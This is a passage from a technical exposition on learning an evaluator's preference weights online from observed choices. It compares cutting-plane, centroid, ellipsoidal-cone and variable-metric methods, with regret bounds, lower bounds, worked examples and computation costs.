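Cutting-plane methods have a long history in optimisation, but their usual guarantees don't carry over to this setting. The classical ellipsoid method, for instance, needs on the order of d² log(1/ε) queries before some boundary passes within ε of the hidden point. An optimiser can stop there, but here the learner must keep answering, and the classical analysis doesn't rule out a large loss on a later answer.

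### Why always guessing the circumcentre fails

The circumcentre gives the best guarantee for a single menu, so an obvious rule is to guess the circumcentre of the current version space in every round. With two features this works well, because every mistake removes at least half of the wedge. If the wedge starts at 90 degrees and no two options are more than a distance of 1 apart, the losses can't exceed

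sin 45° + sin 22.5° + sin 11.25° + … ≈ 1.48

in total, however many rounds there are.

With three features the rule can fail completely. Besbes and colleagues prove that its regret can grow in proportion to T, which is as bad as never learning anything. One case of their construction is easy to follow with a third feature, formality, added to accuracy and brevity. The evaluator weighs accuracy and brevity equally and doesn't care about formality, so w* = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The learner knows at the start that brevity never counts against an answer, and that accuracy matters at least as much as brevity and formality put together, whether the evaluator likes formality or dislikes it:

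w₂ ≥ 0 and w₂ + |w₃| ≤ w₁.

If w₁ is fixed at 1, the candidates form a triangle. Two corners put full weight on formality, one for it and one against it, and the third corner is the true weighting. The triangle has a right angle at the third corner, so the smallest circle around it is centred on the midpoint of the opposite side. The circumcentre is therefore (1, 0, 0), which gives brevity no weight and lies on the edge of the version space.

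The adversary offers a standard answer and a variant that is much longer but very slightly more accurate. In round t, the variant gains t/(2T) units of accuracy for each unit of brevity it gives up, and the two answers are a distance of 1 apart. Under the learner's guess, the small gain in accuracy outweighs the lost brevity, so the learner recommends the variant. The evaluator picks the standard answer. The learner can conclude only that brevity is worth at least t/(2T) times as much as accuracy. This cuts a thin strip off the triangle and leaves a smaller triangle of the same shape, with the new circumcentre again in the middle of its edge. The next variant is just accurate enough for the learner to recommend it again.

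The rounds below use T = 1,000. The angle is measured from the accuracy axis towards the brevity axis, and the true weights are at 45 degrees.

| Round | Learner's guess | Loss in this round | Share of the triangle left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0.71 | 99.9% |
| 250 | 7.1° | 0.61 | 77% |
| 500 | 14.0° | 0.51 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 26.5° | 0.32 | 25% |

The total regret is about 513. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the adversary can make the strips thinner and spread the same movement over more rounds. The one-menu guarantee always holds, since the loss stays below sin α each time. But the rule lets the adversary inflict a large loss while revealing almost nothing.

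### Ellipsoidal cones

Besbes and colleagues repair the rule by enclosing the version space in an ellipsoidal cone, whose cross-section is an ellipse with three features and an ellipsoid with more. The learner uses the cone's axis as its guess, which is always well inside the cone. Any mistake leads to a cut through the axis or beyond it, which removes at least half of the cross-section. The learner then finds the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half, builds a new cone on it and computes the new axis.

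In the formality example, the first enclosing cone is circular, with a half-angle of 45 degrees, and its axis is the same guess as before. The loss from the first mistake is also the same, 0.71, but afterwards the axis moves about 13 degrees towards the true weights, while the circumcentre of the version space moves only 0.03 degrees. To cause another mistake, the adversary has to offer a menu on which the new guess and the true weights disagree, and that menu again cuts the enclosing cone through its axis.

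Repeated enclosing can make the ellipsoid long and thin. Its volume shrinks while its longest axis grows, and the uncertainty angle depends on the longest axis. To prevent this, the learner leaves the cone alone whenever it is already narrow in the direction of δ_t, narrow enough to guarantee a loss of at most d/T. Over T rounds these small losses add up to at most d. Every other mistake shrinks the product of the squared half-axes by a factor of at least e^(1/(d−1)), which limits how many such mistakes there can be. If the initial uncertainty angle α₀ is below 90 degrees and not already tiny, and options are at most a distance of 1 apart, the regret is at most

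2(d − 1)² · ln(10 T tan α₀) + d.

In the formality example with 1,000 rounds this comes to 77, compared with 513 for the circumcentre rule.

A learner that starts with no knowledge of the weights has no such cone, because its candidates point in every direction. After its first mistake, it works only along the line of the observed difference. When a later difference points clearly away from the directions it has covered so far, it adds a dimension and restarts with a new cone. It restarts at most d times. Each restart can begin with a cone so wide that tan α₀ grows like a power of T with an exponent of about d, which contributes a factor of d to the logarithm. Multiplying these two factors of d by the d² from the formula above gives a regret of order d⁴ log T.

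Besbes and colleagues suspected that a tighter enclosing shape might reduce the dependence on d. They tested both versions of the algorithm on simulated shoppers who chose goods within a budget. Over 50 runs, the cone methods had lower average regret than earlier methods based on gradient descent and multiplicative weights, both with 10 features over 1,000 rounds and with 25 features over 5,000 rounds. Prices and budgets were random, so the simulations complement the theorem by showing how the method behaves when no adversary chooses the inputs.

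### The centroid of an inflated version space

Gollapudi and colleagues improve the dependence on the number of features by keeping the version space itself, restricted to weights of length at most one, and measuring its volume. They use Grünbaum's theorem that any flat cut through the centroid, or centre of mass, of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume (about 37 per cent) on each side, in any number of dimensions. A learner that guesses the centroid therefore removes at least this share of the volume with every mistake.

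The loss from a mistake, however, depends on the version space's width rather than its volume. A needle-shaped version space has almost no volume, but two candidates at opposite ends can still be far apart. The volume could keep shrinking forever as the needle gets thinner but no shorter.

The solution is to inflate the version space slightly. In each round the learner guesses the centroid of V_t + (1/T)B, where V_t is the version space and B is the unit ball. This inflated set consists of all points within 1/T of the version space. It always contains a ball of radius 1/T, so its volume can't fall below that of the ball, which limits how many times a mistake can remove a fixed share of the volume.

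The proof sorts the rounds by the width of the version space in the direction v_t. Both w* and the guess lie in the version space, so the loss r_t is at most this width.

- If the width is below 50d/T, the round loses less than 50d/T. All such rounds together lose at most 50d.
- If the width is 50d/T or more, the cut reduces the inflated volume to at most 0.9 times its previous value. The share removed is smaller than Grünbaum's 37 per cent because the learner inflates the set again after cutting it. A round of this kind loses at most 2.

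Measured in units of the volume of B, the inflated volume starts at no more than 2^d and never drops below T^(−d). It can therefore shrink by a factor of at most (2T)^d. With a factor of 0.9 each time, there is room for about 9.5 · d · ln(2T) wide rounds, which lose at most 19 · d · ln(2T). The total loss in the game is then at most

50d + 19 · d · ln(2T),

and the regret is at most twice that. The order of growth is d log T.

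The constants in the regret bound are large. With ten features and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 3,900, which is useless because no learner can lose more than 2,000. With a million rounds, it is about 6,500 out of a possible two million. The theorem is informative about long runs, where it implies that the average loss per round falls almost as fast as 1/T, but it is of little use for learning an evaluator's preferences from a few hundred choices.

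### A bound that is uniform in the horizon

The logarithm of T appears because this proof assumes the maximum loss of 2 in every wide round, even when the version space is barely wide enough to count. A finer proof would inflate the version space by a different radius r in each round, in proportion to the current width. Large losses could then happen only a few times and smaller losses somewhat more often, so the total loss would stay below a bound that doesn't depend on T.

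This idea works in contextual search, a related problem where the learner sees the direction v_t before it guesses and can choose r accordingly. In the cutting game the learner must guess first, and the right centroid depends on a direction it doesn't yet know. Gollapudi and colleagues therefore look for one point that works for every r. Their learner guesses the centre of the John ellipsoid, an ellipsoid inside the version space that would cover the whole space if stretched by a factor of d around its centre.

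A cut through the centre halves the ellipsoid. Since the version space is at most d times as large as the ellipsoid in every direction, its volume can be up to d^d times that of the ellipsoid, so the guaranteed progress is tiny. At a suitable radius r, each mistake removes at least 1/(20d^d) of the inflated volume. For each r there can be at most

20 · d^(d+1) · log(2/r)

such mistakes, each losing at most 200 · d^(d+1) · r. Multiplying the two and summing over r = 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on gives a finite total of order d^(2(d+1)), usually written exp(O(d log d)). The bound is uniform in the horizon, but for ten features d^(2(d+1)) is 10²². At any realistic horizon, the d log T bound is far smaller. The result was important because it proved that total regret can stay finite forever, for any sequence of menus.

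A finite total doesn't imply a finite number of mistakes, since the learner could keep making smaller and smaller ones. It also doesn't imply that the learner recovers the weights, since the menus may never separate the remaining candidates.

This also limits what a developer can do with the learner's current weights. Suppose the learner has gone a million rounds without a mistake, and the developer then stops observing the evaluator and uses ŵ_t as a fixed reward model. The next menu may be one on which the candidates imply different choices. During learning, a mistake there would have led to a cut and could not have been repeated indefinitely. With fixed weights, the system can make the same mistake in every round. The regret bound applies only during learning, so the fixed weights have only the guarantee that the remaining uncertainty angle provides.

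### Is the exponential bound real?

The exponential bound may reflect the proof rather than the John-ellipsoid rule's actual regret. The same bound, exp(O(d log d)), applies to the simplest rule, which guesses the centroid of the version space without inflating it, because a theorem of Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits provides a suitable ellipsoid centred there. In 2021, Gollapudi and colleagues had no example in which either rule does badly, and they left open whether the regret of either is polynomial in d.

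Other algorithms have since achieved finite regret that is polynomial in d. Oki and Sakaue (2026) proved such a bound for menus with a certain exchange structure in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, and methods that keep no version space now achieve one for all menus. It still seems unknown whether either of the two original rules does. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) describes the true regret of the exponential-bound algorithm as a question its inventors left open. Gupta and colleagues' October 2026 comparison of known bounds lists only the exponential bound for the John ellipsoid and no horizon-free improvement for the plain centroid.

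Polynomial bounds were already known in 2021 for two easier versions of the problem. In one, the opponent has to fix the boundary's direction before seeing p_t and can only choose which side to keep. Gollapudi and colleagues trace the centroid of V_t + rB as r grows from zero to infinity, and the learner picks at random from about d⁴ points spaced along this path. One of them is close to the right centroid, and picking it occasionally is enough to keep expected regret to order d⁵ log² d. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* that this version covers menus that are line segments. For a linear reward, choosing from such a menu is in effect a pairwise comparison between its two ends.

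In the other version, the learner recommends a list, and its loss is only the gap between the evaluator's choice and the best option on the list. The list includes the best option for each point along the path, and the learner's regret is of order d² log d. The proof uses a list of about 200d⁴ entries, or two million for ten features, far more than the several routes a map service shows. Many entries would be duplicates in practice, since nearby weightings usually favour the same route.

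### No learner can do better than √d

Some regret is unavoidable, because the learner has to find out about each feature somehow. Let e_i be the option with a 1 for feature i and 0 for every other feature. In round i, for i from 1 to d, the adversary offers the menu {+e_i, −e_i}. Before the game starts, it draws the weights at random:

w* = (±1/√d, ±1/√d, …, ±1/√d),

with an independent fair coin toss for each sign. This vector has length one, since its d squared entries each equal 1/d.

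The better option in round i depends only on the i-th sign. Earlier choices revealed other signs and carry no information about this one, so any recommendation is wrong with probability one half. A wrong recommendation loses 2/√d, the difference between a reward of +1/√d and one of −1/√d. The expected loss is therefore 1/√d per round, and after d rounds the expected regret is

d · 1/√d = √d.

Later rounds can't reduce this regret, because no round has negative regret. The regret is averaged over the random signs, so for every learner there is at least one fixed w* with expected regret of √d or more. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* gives this result for every horizon of at least d rounds. It applies to improper learners, randomised learners and those with unlimited computing power. With 100 features the lower bound is 10, even though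 the adversary uses only pairwise comparisons and the evaluator never errs.

Some papers give a lower bound of order d instead because they measure rewards on a different scale. Sakaue and colleagues fix a number B, the largest value that (w − w′)·(x − x′) can take for any two candidates and any two options on the same menu. Their adversary also tests one feature per round, but its options have length (B/4)√d, which grows with the number of features. A guess then loses B/4 on average in every round, for a total of Bd/4. If the options are scaled down to length one, B becomes 4/√d and the total is √d again.

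The same thing happens when each weight can range from −1 to 1. The weight vector can then have length √d, and each of the d rounds loses 1 on average. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* notes that a lower bound of order d under this convention rescales to √d in the unit ball. With B held fixed, the centroid rule's d log T would be within a factor of log T of the lower bound, but in the unit ball the gap also includes a factor of √d.

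### What it costs to remember every cut

Under the centroid rule, the learner must store every mistake as a separate constraint on the weights and use all of these constraints to compute its next guess. After T rounds there may be on the order of T constraints. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (2026) criticises cutting-plane methods for this reason, since their running time per round grows polynomially with T.

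Sakaue and colleagues estimate the cost for the inflated centroid. Computing a centroid exactly is intractable in general, so the learner approximates it by sampling points and checking whether they belong to the set. An accuracy of 1/T takes about d⁴T² checks, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each check compares a point with up to T constraints in d dimensions, which takes about dT operations. That makes

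d⁴T² · dT = d⁵T³

operations per round, before counting the extra work that the inflation causes. With ten features and 1,000 rounds this is 10¹⁴ operations for a single recommendation. It is an estimate for a straightforward implementation, so a cleverer one might do better.

The ellipsoidal-cone method does not seem to need the order-T constraints that Sakaue and colleagues attribute to both it and the centroid rule. As Besbes and colleagues specify the algorithm, it carries forward the current cone, which takes about d² numbers to describe, and at most d of the observed differences. For the version that starts from a narrow enough cone, they state that the work in each round depends only on d. The cones do not preserve the exact shape of the version space, which reduces computation but also contributes to their weaker regret bound of d⁴ log T. Among the version-space rules, a learner thus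 has to choose between low regret and fast computation. Sakaue and colleagues avoid this choice with a method that keeps no version space and still achieves d log T regret.

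## Lower regret without keeping a version space

If the only goal is low regret, a learner doesn't need to keep the set of weights that fit. It can keep one estimate and, after each mistake, move it towards the difference between the evaluator's choice and its own recommendation. By October 2026, methods of this kind had reached a regret of order √d, which no learner can improve on by more than a constant factor. They also need far less computation than the centroid rule.

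### Moving one estimate

As Sakaue and colleagues recount, Bärmann and colleagues were the first to apply online learning to this problem, in 2017. The simplest version is online gradient descent. With δ_t = x_t − x̂_t, the evaluator's choice minus the learner's recommendation, the update is

ŵ_{t+1} = ŵ_t + η δ_t,

where η is a small step size. In the first round of the running example, the learner recommends (0.2, 0.6) and the evaluator picks (0.6, 0.2). The difference is (0.4, −0.4), so the learner raises the weight on accuracy and lowers the weight on brevity by the same amount. After a correct recommendation the difference is zero and nothing changes.

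Expanding the squared distance to the true weights shows why this works:

‖w* − ŵ_{t+1}‖² = ‖w* − ŵ_t‖² − 2η (w* − ŵ_t)·δ_t + η²‖δ_t‖².

Since x̂_t is the best option under ŵ_t, the product ŵ_t·δ_t is zero or negative. The middle term therefore brings the estimate closer by at least 2η times the regret of the round. The last term is the cost of overshooting, at most 4η² when options have length at most one. If the learner starts at zero, the squared distance starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so

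2η R_T ≤ 1 + 4η²T.

Setting η = 1/(2√T) gives R_T ≤ 2√T. This bound doesn't depend on the number of features, but it grows with the horizon. The learner takes the same size of step in a direction it has corrected many times as in one it has never tried.

### Adding a matrix

A d × d matrix can record how often the learner has already made corrections in each direction. Sakaue and colleagues used one in 2025 to match the centroid rule's d log T with a method called the online Newton step. Newton-type methods learn quickly when the loss function is curved, and the loss behind gradient descent is a straight line. Sakaue and colleagues therefore added a square:

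f_t(w) = −η (w − ŵ_t)·δ_t + η² ((w − ŵ_t)·δ_t)².

This loss is zero at the learner's own estimate and −ηa_t + η²a_t² at the true weights, where a_t = (w* − ŵ_t)·δ_t. By the standard guarantee for the online Newton step, the learner's total loss exceeds that of any fixed w by at most C · d log T, for some constant C. Taking w = w* shows that the sum of ηa_t − η²a_t² over all rounds is at most C · d log T.

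This step uses rational response, which ensures that a_t is never negative. If B is the largest possible value of a_t and η = 1/(5B), the squared term cancels at most a fifth of the linear term. The sum of the a_t is then at most 6.25 · BC · d log T, and the regret is no larger.

Each update takes about d² operations, however long the run, plus a projection that brings the estimate back into the set of allowed weights. For the unit ball the projection takes about d³ operations. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* removes this step by noting that a recommendation depends only on the direction of the estimate. The estimate can be as long as it likes, so there is no reason to pull it back. The resulting method resembles an older algorithm for classification, the second-order perceptron. It stores the sum of the differences and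 a matrix built from them,

S_t = δ_1 + … + δ_t and A_t = λI + δ_1δ_1ᵀ + … + δ_tδ_tᵀ,

and uses ŵ_{t+1} = A_t⁻¹S_t. Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant. Multiplying by A_t⁻¹ shortens the estimate in directions where the learner has already made many corrections.

The regret of this method is exactly w*·S_T, which leads to a short proof:

1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, R_T² ≤ (w*ᵀA_T w*) · (S_TᵀA_T⁻¹S_T).
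2. The first factor is λ‖w*‖² plus the sum of the squared per-round regrets. Each regret lies between 0 and 2, so the factor is at most λ + 2R_T.
3. The second factor grows by at most δ_tᵀA_t⁻¹δ_t per round, because ŵ_t·δ_t ≤ 0. These increments add up to at most L = log det(A_T/λ), which is at most d · log(1 + 4T/(λd)).

Together these give R_T² ≤ (λ + 2R_T)L, and therefore R_T ≤ 2L + √(λL), which is again of order d log T. In the paper's experiments, this method was faster and had lower regret than the online Newton step.

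The determinant is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how far the matrix stretches space along d perpendicular directions. L is therefore a sum of d logarithms, each of which can grow without bound as corrections accumulate. Removing log T requires a different way of measuring the matrix.

### The variable metric

In September 2026, Cai and colleagues found a method that achieves lower regret without keeping a version space. Their method is based on the cutting game from the previous section, in which the learner picks a point p_t, receives a unit vector v_t, and incurs a loss r_t = (w* − p_t)·v_t. A learner's regret is at most twice its total loss in this game.

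The method keeps the point p_t and a matrix H_t, called the metric. At the start p_1 = 0 and H_1 is the identity matrix. After receiving v_t, the learner computes

s_t = √(v_tᵀ H_t⁻¹ v_t)

H_{t+1} = H_t + (τ/s_t) v_t v_tᵀ

p_{t+1} = p_t + α H_{t+1}⁻¹ v_t

with τ = 1/(6d) and α = 1/(2√3 d). The number s_t is 1 for a direction the learner has never explored and shrinks as the metric stretches along that direction. The steps shrink with it.

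The new ingredient is the division by s_t, called self-normalisation. It reduces the sum of the s_t², which controls the regret. For example, with one feature, the metric is a single number h and s_t² = 1/h. Without the division, h grows by τ in each round, so s_t² falls roughly like 1/(τt) and the sum grows like (log T)/τ. With the division, h grows by τ√h in each round, so √h rises by about τ/2, s_t² falls like 1/t², and the sum never exceeds a constant of about 2/τ.

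**Distance contraction.** Let D_t be the distance from p_t to w* measured in the current metric, so that

D_t² = (p_t − w*)ᵀ H_t (p_t − w*).

Expanding the square after one update gives

D_{t+1}² ≤ D_t² + (τ/s_t) r_t² − 2α r_t + α² s_t².

The term −2αr_t is the progress from moving towards w*. The term α²s_t² is the cost of overshooting, as in gradient descent. The remaining term, (τ/s_t)r_t², appears because stretching the metric makes the same gap count for more. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality r_t ≤ D_t s_t, so this term is at most τD_t r_t. If τD_t ≤ α, it uses up no more than half of the progress, which leaves

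D_{t+1}² ≤ D_t² − α r_t + α² s_t².

Adding this up over all rounds shows that α times the total loss is at most D_1² plus α² times the sum of the s_t².

**The trace potential.** To bound that sum, Cai and colleagues track tr(H_t^(−1/2)). If the metric's eigenvalues are h_1, …, h_d, this is

1/√h_1 + 1/√h_2 + … + 1/√h_d.

The sum of 1/√h over all eigenvalues h starts at d, because every eigenvalue is initially 1, and it can never fall below zero. If v_t points along a direction with eigenvalue h, then s_t = 1/√h and the update multiplies h by 1 + τs_t. The corresponding term of the sum drops from s_t to s_t/√(1 + τs_t), a fall of at least τs_t²/4. Klein's inequality gives the same minimum fall for other directions. The total fall can't exceed d, so the s_t² add up to at most 4d/τ = 24d², however many rounds there are.

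**The bound.** If w* has length at most one, then D_1² ≤ 1. As long as the contraction inequality has applied in every earlier round,

D_t² ≤ 1 + α² · 24d² = 1 + 2 = 3.

That gives τD_t ≤ √3/(6d) = α, which is the condition for applying the inequality again. The inequality therefore applies in every round, and α times the total loss is at most 3. So the total loss is at most 6√3 · d, or about 10.4d, and the regret is at most twice that, about 20.8d. This bound does not depend on the number of rounds, and each round takes about d² operations plus one search for the best option.

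Dewasurendra had achieved regret of order d a month earlier with a voting rule, but the rule's computation grows like T to a power proportional to d. Cogentic, an AI system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the main result of Cai and colleagues. The researchers gave it an initial prompt and no further help, then checked and extended its proof.

One of their extensions lowers the regret bound when the differences δ_t span only a few dimensions. It restarts with larger and larger guesses at the number of dimensions, k, and has regret of at most 84k. If only five of 100 features ever vary within a menu, the bound is 420 instead of about 2,080, but the learner finds out nothing about the other 95 weights.

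### The method on the running example

In the running example, suppose the same two menus alternate. The first menu contains (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6), and the second contains (0.3, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.2). The evaluator always picks the first answer listed. With d = 2, the constants are α = 0.144 and τ = 0.083. As before, the learner starts with equal weights and breaks the first tie wrongly.

| Round | Menu | Guess | Recommendation | Next guess |
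|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 45° | wrong | −45° |
| 2 | second | −45° | wrong | 24° |
| 3 | first | 24° | right | 24° |
| 4 | second | 24° | wrong | 94° |
| 5 | first | 94° | wrong | 35° |
| 6 | second | 35° | right | 35° |

From round 6 on, the guess fits both choices and the learner makes no further mistakes on these menus. Its total regret is 0.32, twice that of the learner that always guessed the middle of the version space.

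The early guesses swing widely because p_t starts at zero and is still very short, so a small step can change its direction completely. The guess of −45 degrees gives brevity a negative weight, although the example assumed that brevity never counts against an answer. The method doesn't use that assumption or check a new guess against earlier choices. After round 2 the version space runs from 26.6 to 45 degrees, but the guess is at 24, so the learner repeats its mistake when the second menu returns. A learner that guesses inside the version space can't repeat a mistake, except when it breaks a tie wrongly.

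### Reaching √d

An adversary can force a regret of √d, so the best upper bound was still a factor of √d above the lower bound. Cai and colleagues showed that this gap disappears if the learner finds out the size of r_t after each round. The learner then knows the exact value of w*·v_t and can guess the shortest vector that agrees with all the values so far. A round can cause a loss only if v_t isn't a linear combination of earlier directions, so at most d rounds do. The squared losses add up to at most 1, so the total loss is at most √d by Cauchy–Schwarz. However, an evaluator's choice doesn't reveal the size of r_t.

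Later in September 2026, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* achieved regret of order √d from choices alone. The learner is randomised and improper, so it does not derive its recommendations from an estimate of w*. For every pair of options x and y, it uses only the features to build a comparison matrix at each of several scales. Each scale also has a unit vector, built from polynomials in the unknown weights, that gives the comparison matrix a positive value exactly when y has the higher reward. The matrices at scale k respond most strongly to reward differences of around 2^(−k) times the distance between the options.

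The learner keeps a matrix of scores for each scale. It uses these to work out how strongly the past choices favour each option on the menu over every other. It then solves a linear programme to find the probabilities with which to recommend each option, so that the scores don't favour any single option over the random recommendation on average. Such probabilities always exist, for the same reason that a fair two-player game has a strategy that never loses on average. After seeing the evaluator's choice, the learner updates the scores at every scale.

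The regret is at most a constant times the sum of 2^(−k) · log d_k over all scales, where d_k is the number of rows in the matrices at scale k. Around the scale where 2^k is close to √d, log d_k is of order d, so the term is of order √d. The terms shrink geometrically on both sides of that scale, so the whole sum is also of order √d.

The explicit bound is 2²¹ · √d, or about two million times √d. With 100 features, the first round already uses polynomials of degree 34 and matrices with more than 10³¹ rows. The theorem is valuable because it settled how regret has to depend on d. Its existence guarantees have been checked with AI assistance in Lean, a program that verifies proofs line by line. The check takes some standard theorems as given.

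### Undoing old stretches

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues reached the same order with a deterministic, proper learner that runs in polynomial time. They started from Cai and colleagues' method and asked why it loses a factor of √d.

Every stretch of the metric permanently increases the measured distance to w*, so Cai and colleagues have to keep each stretch, and therefore each step, small. Making the stretches heavier with no other change would stop the learner's progress. Suppose that d = 100, the true weights are w* = (1, 0, …, 0), and the opponent answers with that same direction in every round. With the heavier stretches that Gupta and colleagues use, each step would be a ninth shorter than the one before. The steps would cover at most 0.3 of the distance of 1 in total, so the learner would lose at least 0.7 in every round.

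Their solution is to remove a stretch once it has served its purpose. The metric is

H = I + the sum of γ_i v_i v_iᵀ over all active stretches i, with γ_i = 1/(8s_i²).

Each stretch has a slab containing all points within 4αs_i² of the point where the learner made the stretch, measured along v_i. In each round the guess moves continuously in the direction H⁻¹v_t for a time α = 1/(3√d). When it reaches the edge of a slab, the learner removes that stretch from the metric, which changes the path's direction. At the end of the round the learner adds a new stretch along v_t. With 100 features, α is 0.033, compared with 0.0029 for Cai and colleagues, and the first stretch has a weight of 1/8 instead of 1/600.

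The proof balances what a stretch adds to the squared distance against what its removal takes away. Let a be the remaining distance to w* along v_t when the learner makes the stretch, and let Δ be how far the guess has moved along v_t by the time the stretch goes. Making the stretch adds γa² and removing it subtracts γ(a − Δ)². The net addition is

γa² − γ(a − Δ)² = 2γaΔ − γΔ².

The a² term cancels, whereas in the earlier method it remained and controlling it required tiny stretches. At the edge of the slab, Δ has size 4αs_t², so 2γaΔ is at most α|a|, about half the step's progress of 2αr_t. The other term, γΔ², equals 2α²s_t². Half of it accounts for the step itself, and the other half allows for the distance the guess had already moved during round t.

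The path has to turn exactly at the edge because removing a stretch too early would make γΔ² too small, and removing it too late would make 2γaΔ too large.

Some stretches are never removed. For these, Gupta and colleagues use the trace of the inverse metric, which again starts at d and can't become negative. It limits the sum of s_t² over the surviving stretches to 9d. The total loss in the game is then at most (51/8)√d, and the regret at most

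(51/4)√d = 12.75√d.

The extra bookkeeping adds computation, which grows with the number of active stretches, and round t may have up to t − 1 of them. A variant that skips very small stretches needs about d² log T operations per round on average, with almost the same regret. The paper leaves open whether a learner can achieve regret of order √d with a running time that doesn't depend on T.

Colosseum, an AI system built on Gemini 4, produced the entire original proof, and Lean has verified all the results in the paper.

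### What the constants mean

The table compares the guarantees for 100 features, with weights and options of length at most one. The perceptron's figures use λ = 1 and would be lower if λ were chosen to suit the horizon. Any learner can lose at most 2 per round.

| Method | 1,000 rounds | 1 million rounds | 1 billion rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for every learner | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Inflated centroid (version space) | 38,900 | 65,100 | 91,400 |
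| Gradient descent | 63 | 2,000 | 63,200 |
| Second-order perceptron | 760 | 2,150 | 3,540 |
| Variable metric | 2,080 | 2,080 | 2,080 |
| Matrix weights | 21 million | 21 million | 21 million |
| Revocable metric | 128 | 128 | 128 |

The revocable metric comes within a factor of 13 of the lower bound. The matrix-weight bound has a better order than the variable-metric bound, but it is lower only when there are more than ten billion features.

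Gradient descent, the oldest method, has the best guarantee for short runs. Its regret bound of 2√T stays below 128 for roughly the first 4,000 rounds, which is a long time for a person answering one comparison after another. A bound that doesn't grow with the number of rounds matters more for a map service with millions of trips, or for an AI judge that can make choices around the clock.

These figures are worst-case limits, and actual regret may be far lower. The proof behind the centroid rule's figures uses loose constants, so those figures are weak evidence that the rule would do worse in practice. The difference in computation is much clearer. With 100 features and 1,000 rounds, one centroid recommendation takes 10¹⁹ operations by the earlier estimate of d⁵T³, while a variable-metric update takes on the order of 10⁴.

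### When wrong answers are clearly wrong

Before these general results, several researchers obtained finite regret by assuming that the evaluator's choices are never close. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025), in *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*, require a number g > 0 such that

w*·(x − x′) ≥ g‖x − x′‖

for the evaluator's choice x and every other option x′ on every menu. They prove a regret of order 1/g² for a relative of gradient descent that doesn't need to know g.

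The regret is at most Σ, the sum of the a_t, so it is enough to bound Σ. The method guarantees that Σ is at most a constant times the square root of the total squared length of the differences δ_t. Under the gap condition, g‖δ_t‖ ≤ a_t, so this total squared length is at most a constant times Σ/g². Hence Σ is at most a constant times √Σ/g, so Σ, and therefore the regret, is at most of order 1/g².

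In the running example, the first menu has a reward difference of 0.08 between answers that are 0.57 apart, so g can be at most 0.14, and 1/g² is about 50. Geometrically, g is the sine of the angle between the true weights and the nearest tipping point. Here the weights are at 36.9 degrees and the tipping point is at 45, so the angle is 8.1 degrees. The condition is reasonable for some problems with whole-number weights and features, such as shortest paths, provided there is always a unique best option.

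The gap also limits how much the learner can find out about the weights. If no menu has a tipping point within 8.1 degrees of the true weights, no choice can rule out a weighting that close to them. The condition makes good recommendations easier by excluding the menus that would identify the weights more precisely.

*Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* covers menus whose features are whole numbers and whose best option is always unique. Its method requires only that some weight vector, possibly different from the evaluator's, makes the evaluator's choice win by a fixed margin on every menu. Such a vector always exists when features are whole numbers, but the guaranteed margin can be tiny. For ten features that each range over ten points, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, it is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸. The online Newton step can handle such a small margin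 because its regret depends on the margin only logarithmically, and the logarithm here is about −40.

The resulting regret is of order d² · m log m, where m (about 32 in this example) is the length of the vector of feature ranges. On the same menus, the later method of Gupta and colleagues guarantees regret of at most 6.4 · m√d, which is lower for all but the smallest problems.

The integer result still limits the number of mistakes, which a finite regret bound alone doesn't do, though that limit can be exponential in d. If every wrong recommendation is known to lose at least ε, a finite regret bound gives a simpler limit of R_T/ε mistakes. With two features and a minimum loss of 0.08, the revocable metric would make at most 225 mistakes.

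### No record of what remains possible

All these methods except the matrix weights produce a weight vector that can score any option, so in that sense they supply a reward model. However, they don't give the set of other weight vectors that would explain the evaluator's choices equally well.

The metric might seem to fill this gap, since it records which directions the learner has explored. For the method of Cai and colleagues, the proof even implies a region that must contain the true weights, namely all w with

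(w − p_t)ᵀ H_t (w − p_t) ≤ 3.

But this ellipsoid is far looser than the version space. A version-space learner that starts with no knowledge of the weights has ruled out half of all directions after its first mistake. With 100 features, the ellipsoid at that point still contains every weight vector of length up to one, so it hasn't ruled out any direction.

Gupta and colleagues point out that their slabs don't exclude any weights either, and that w* may lie anywhere relative to them. Their theorem guarantees only that the final guess is within about 1.46 of w*, whereas the starting guess of zero was already within 1.

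In the running example, the variable-metric learner settles at 35 degrees, where it ranks the terse answer (0.3, 0.9) above the long one (0.8, 0.1). The two observed choices don't determine this ranking, but the estimate alone doesn't show that. The length of p_t doesn't indicate confidence either, since it depends on the step sizes and has no effect on the recommendations.

A developer can recover the missing information by saving the menus and choices while a fast method makes the recommendations. To check whether the record settles the ranking of two new answers, x and x′, the developer solves two linear programmes for the smallest and largest values of w·(x − x′) among the weights of bounded size that fit every saved choice. If one value is negative and the other positive, the record does not settle the ranking. The computation grows with the length of the record, but it is needed only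 when someone wants to know how far to trust a score, not in every round.

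## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

So far, the menus have come from the evaluator's everyday choices, a random source or an adversary. But a market researcher writing a questionnaire, or a developer asking people to compare a robot's movements, can choose the menus. A regret bound leaves the weights uncertain in directions the menus never tested. A learner that designs its own menus can test every direction until the uncertainty angle is small, so what matters is how few comparisons it needs.

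### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose a comparison would leave a share m of the version space after one answer and 1 − m after the other. If every surviving candidate is equally likely to be the true one, the answer carries on average

H(m) = −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m) bits.

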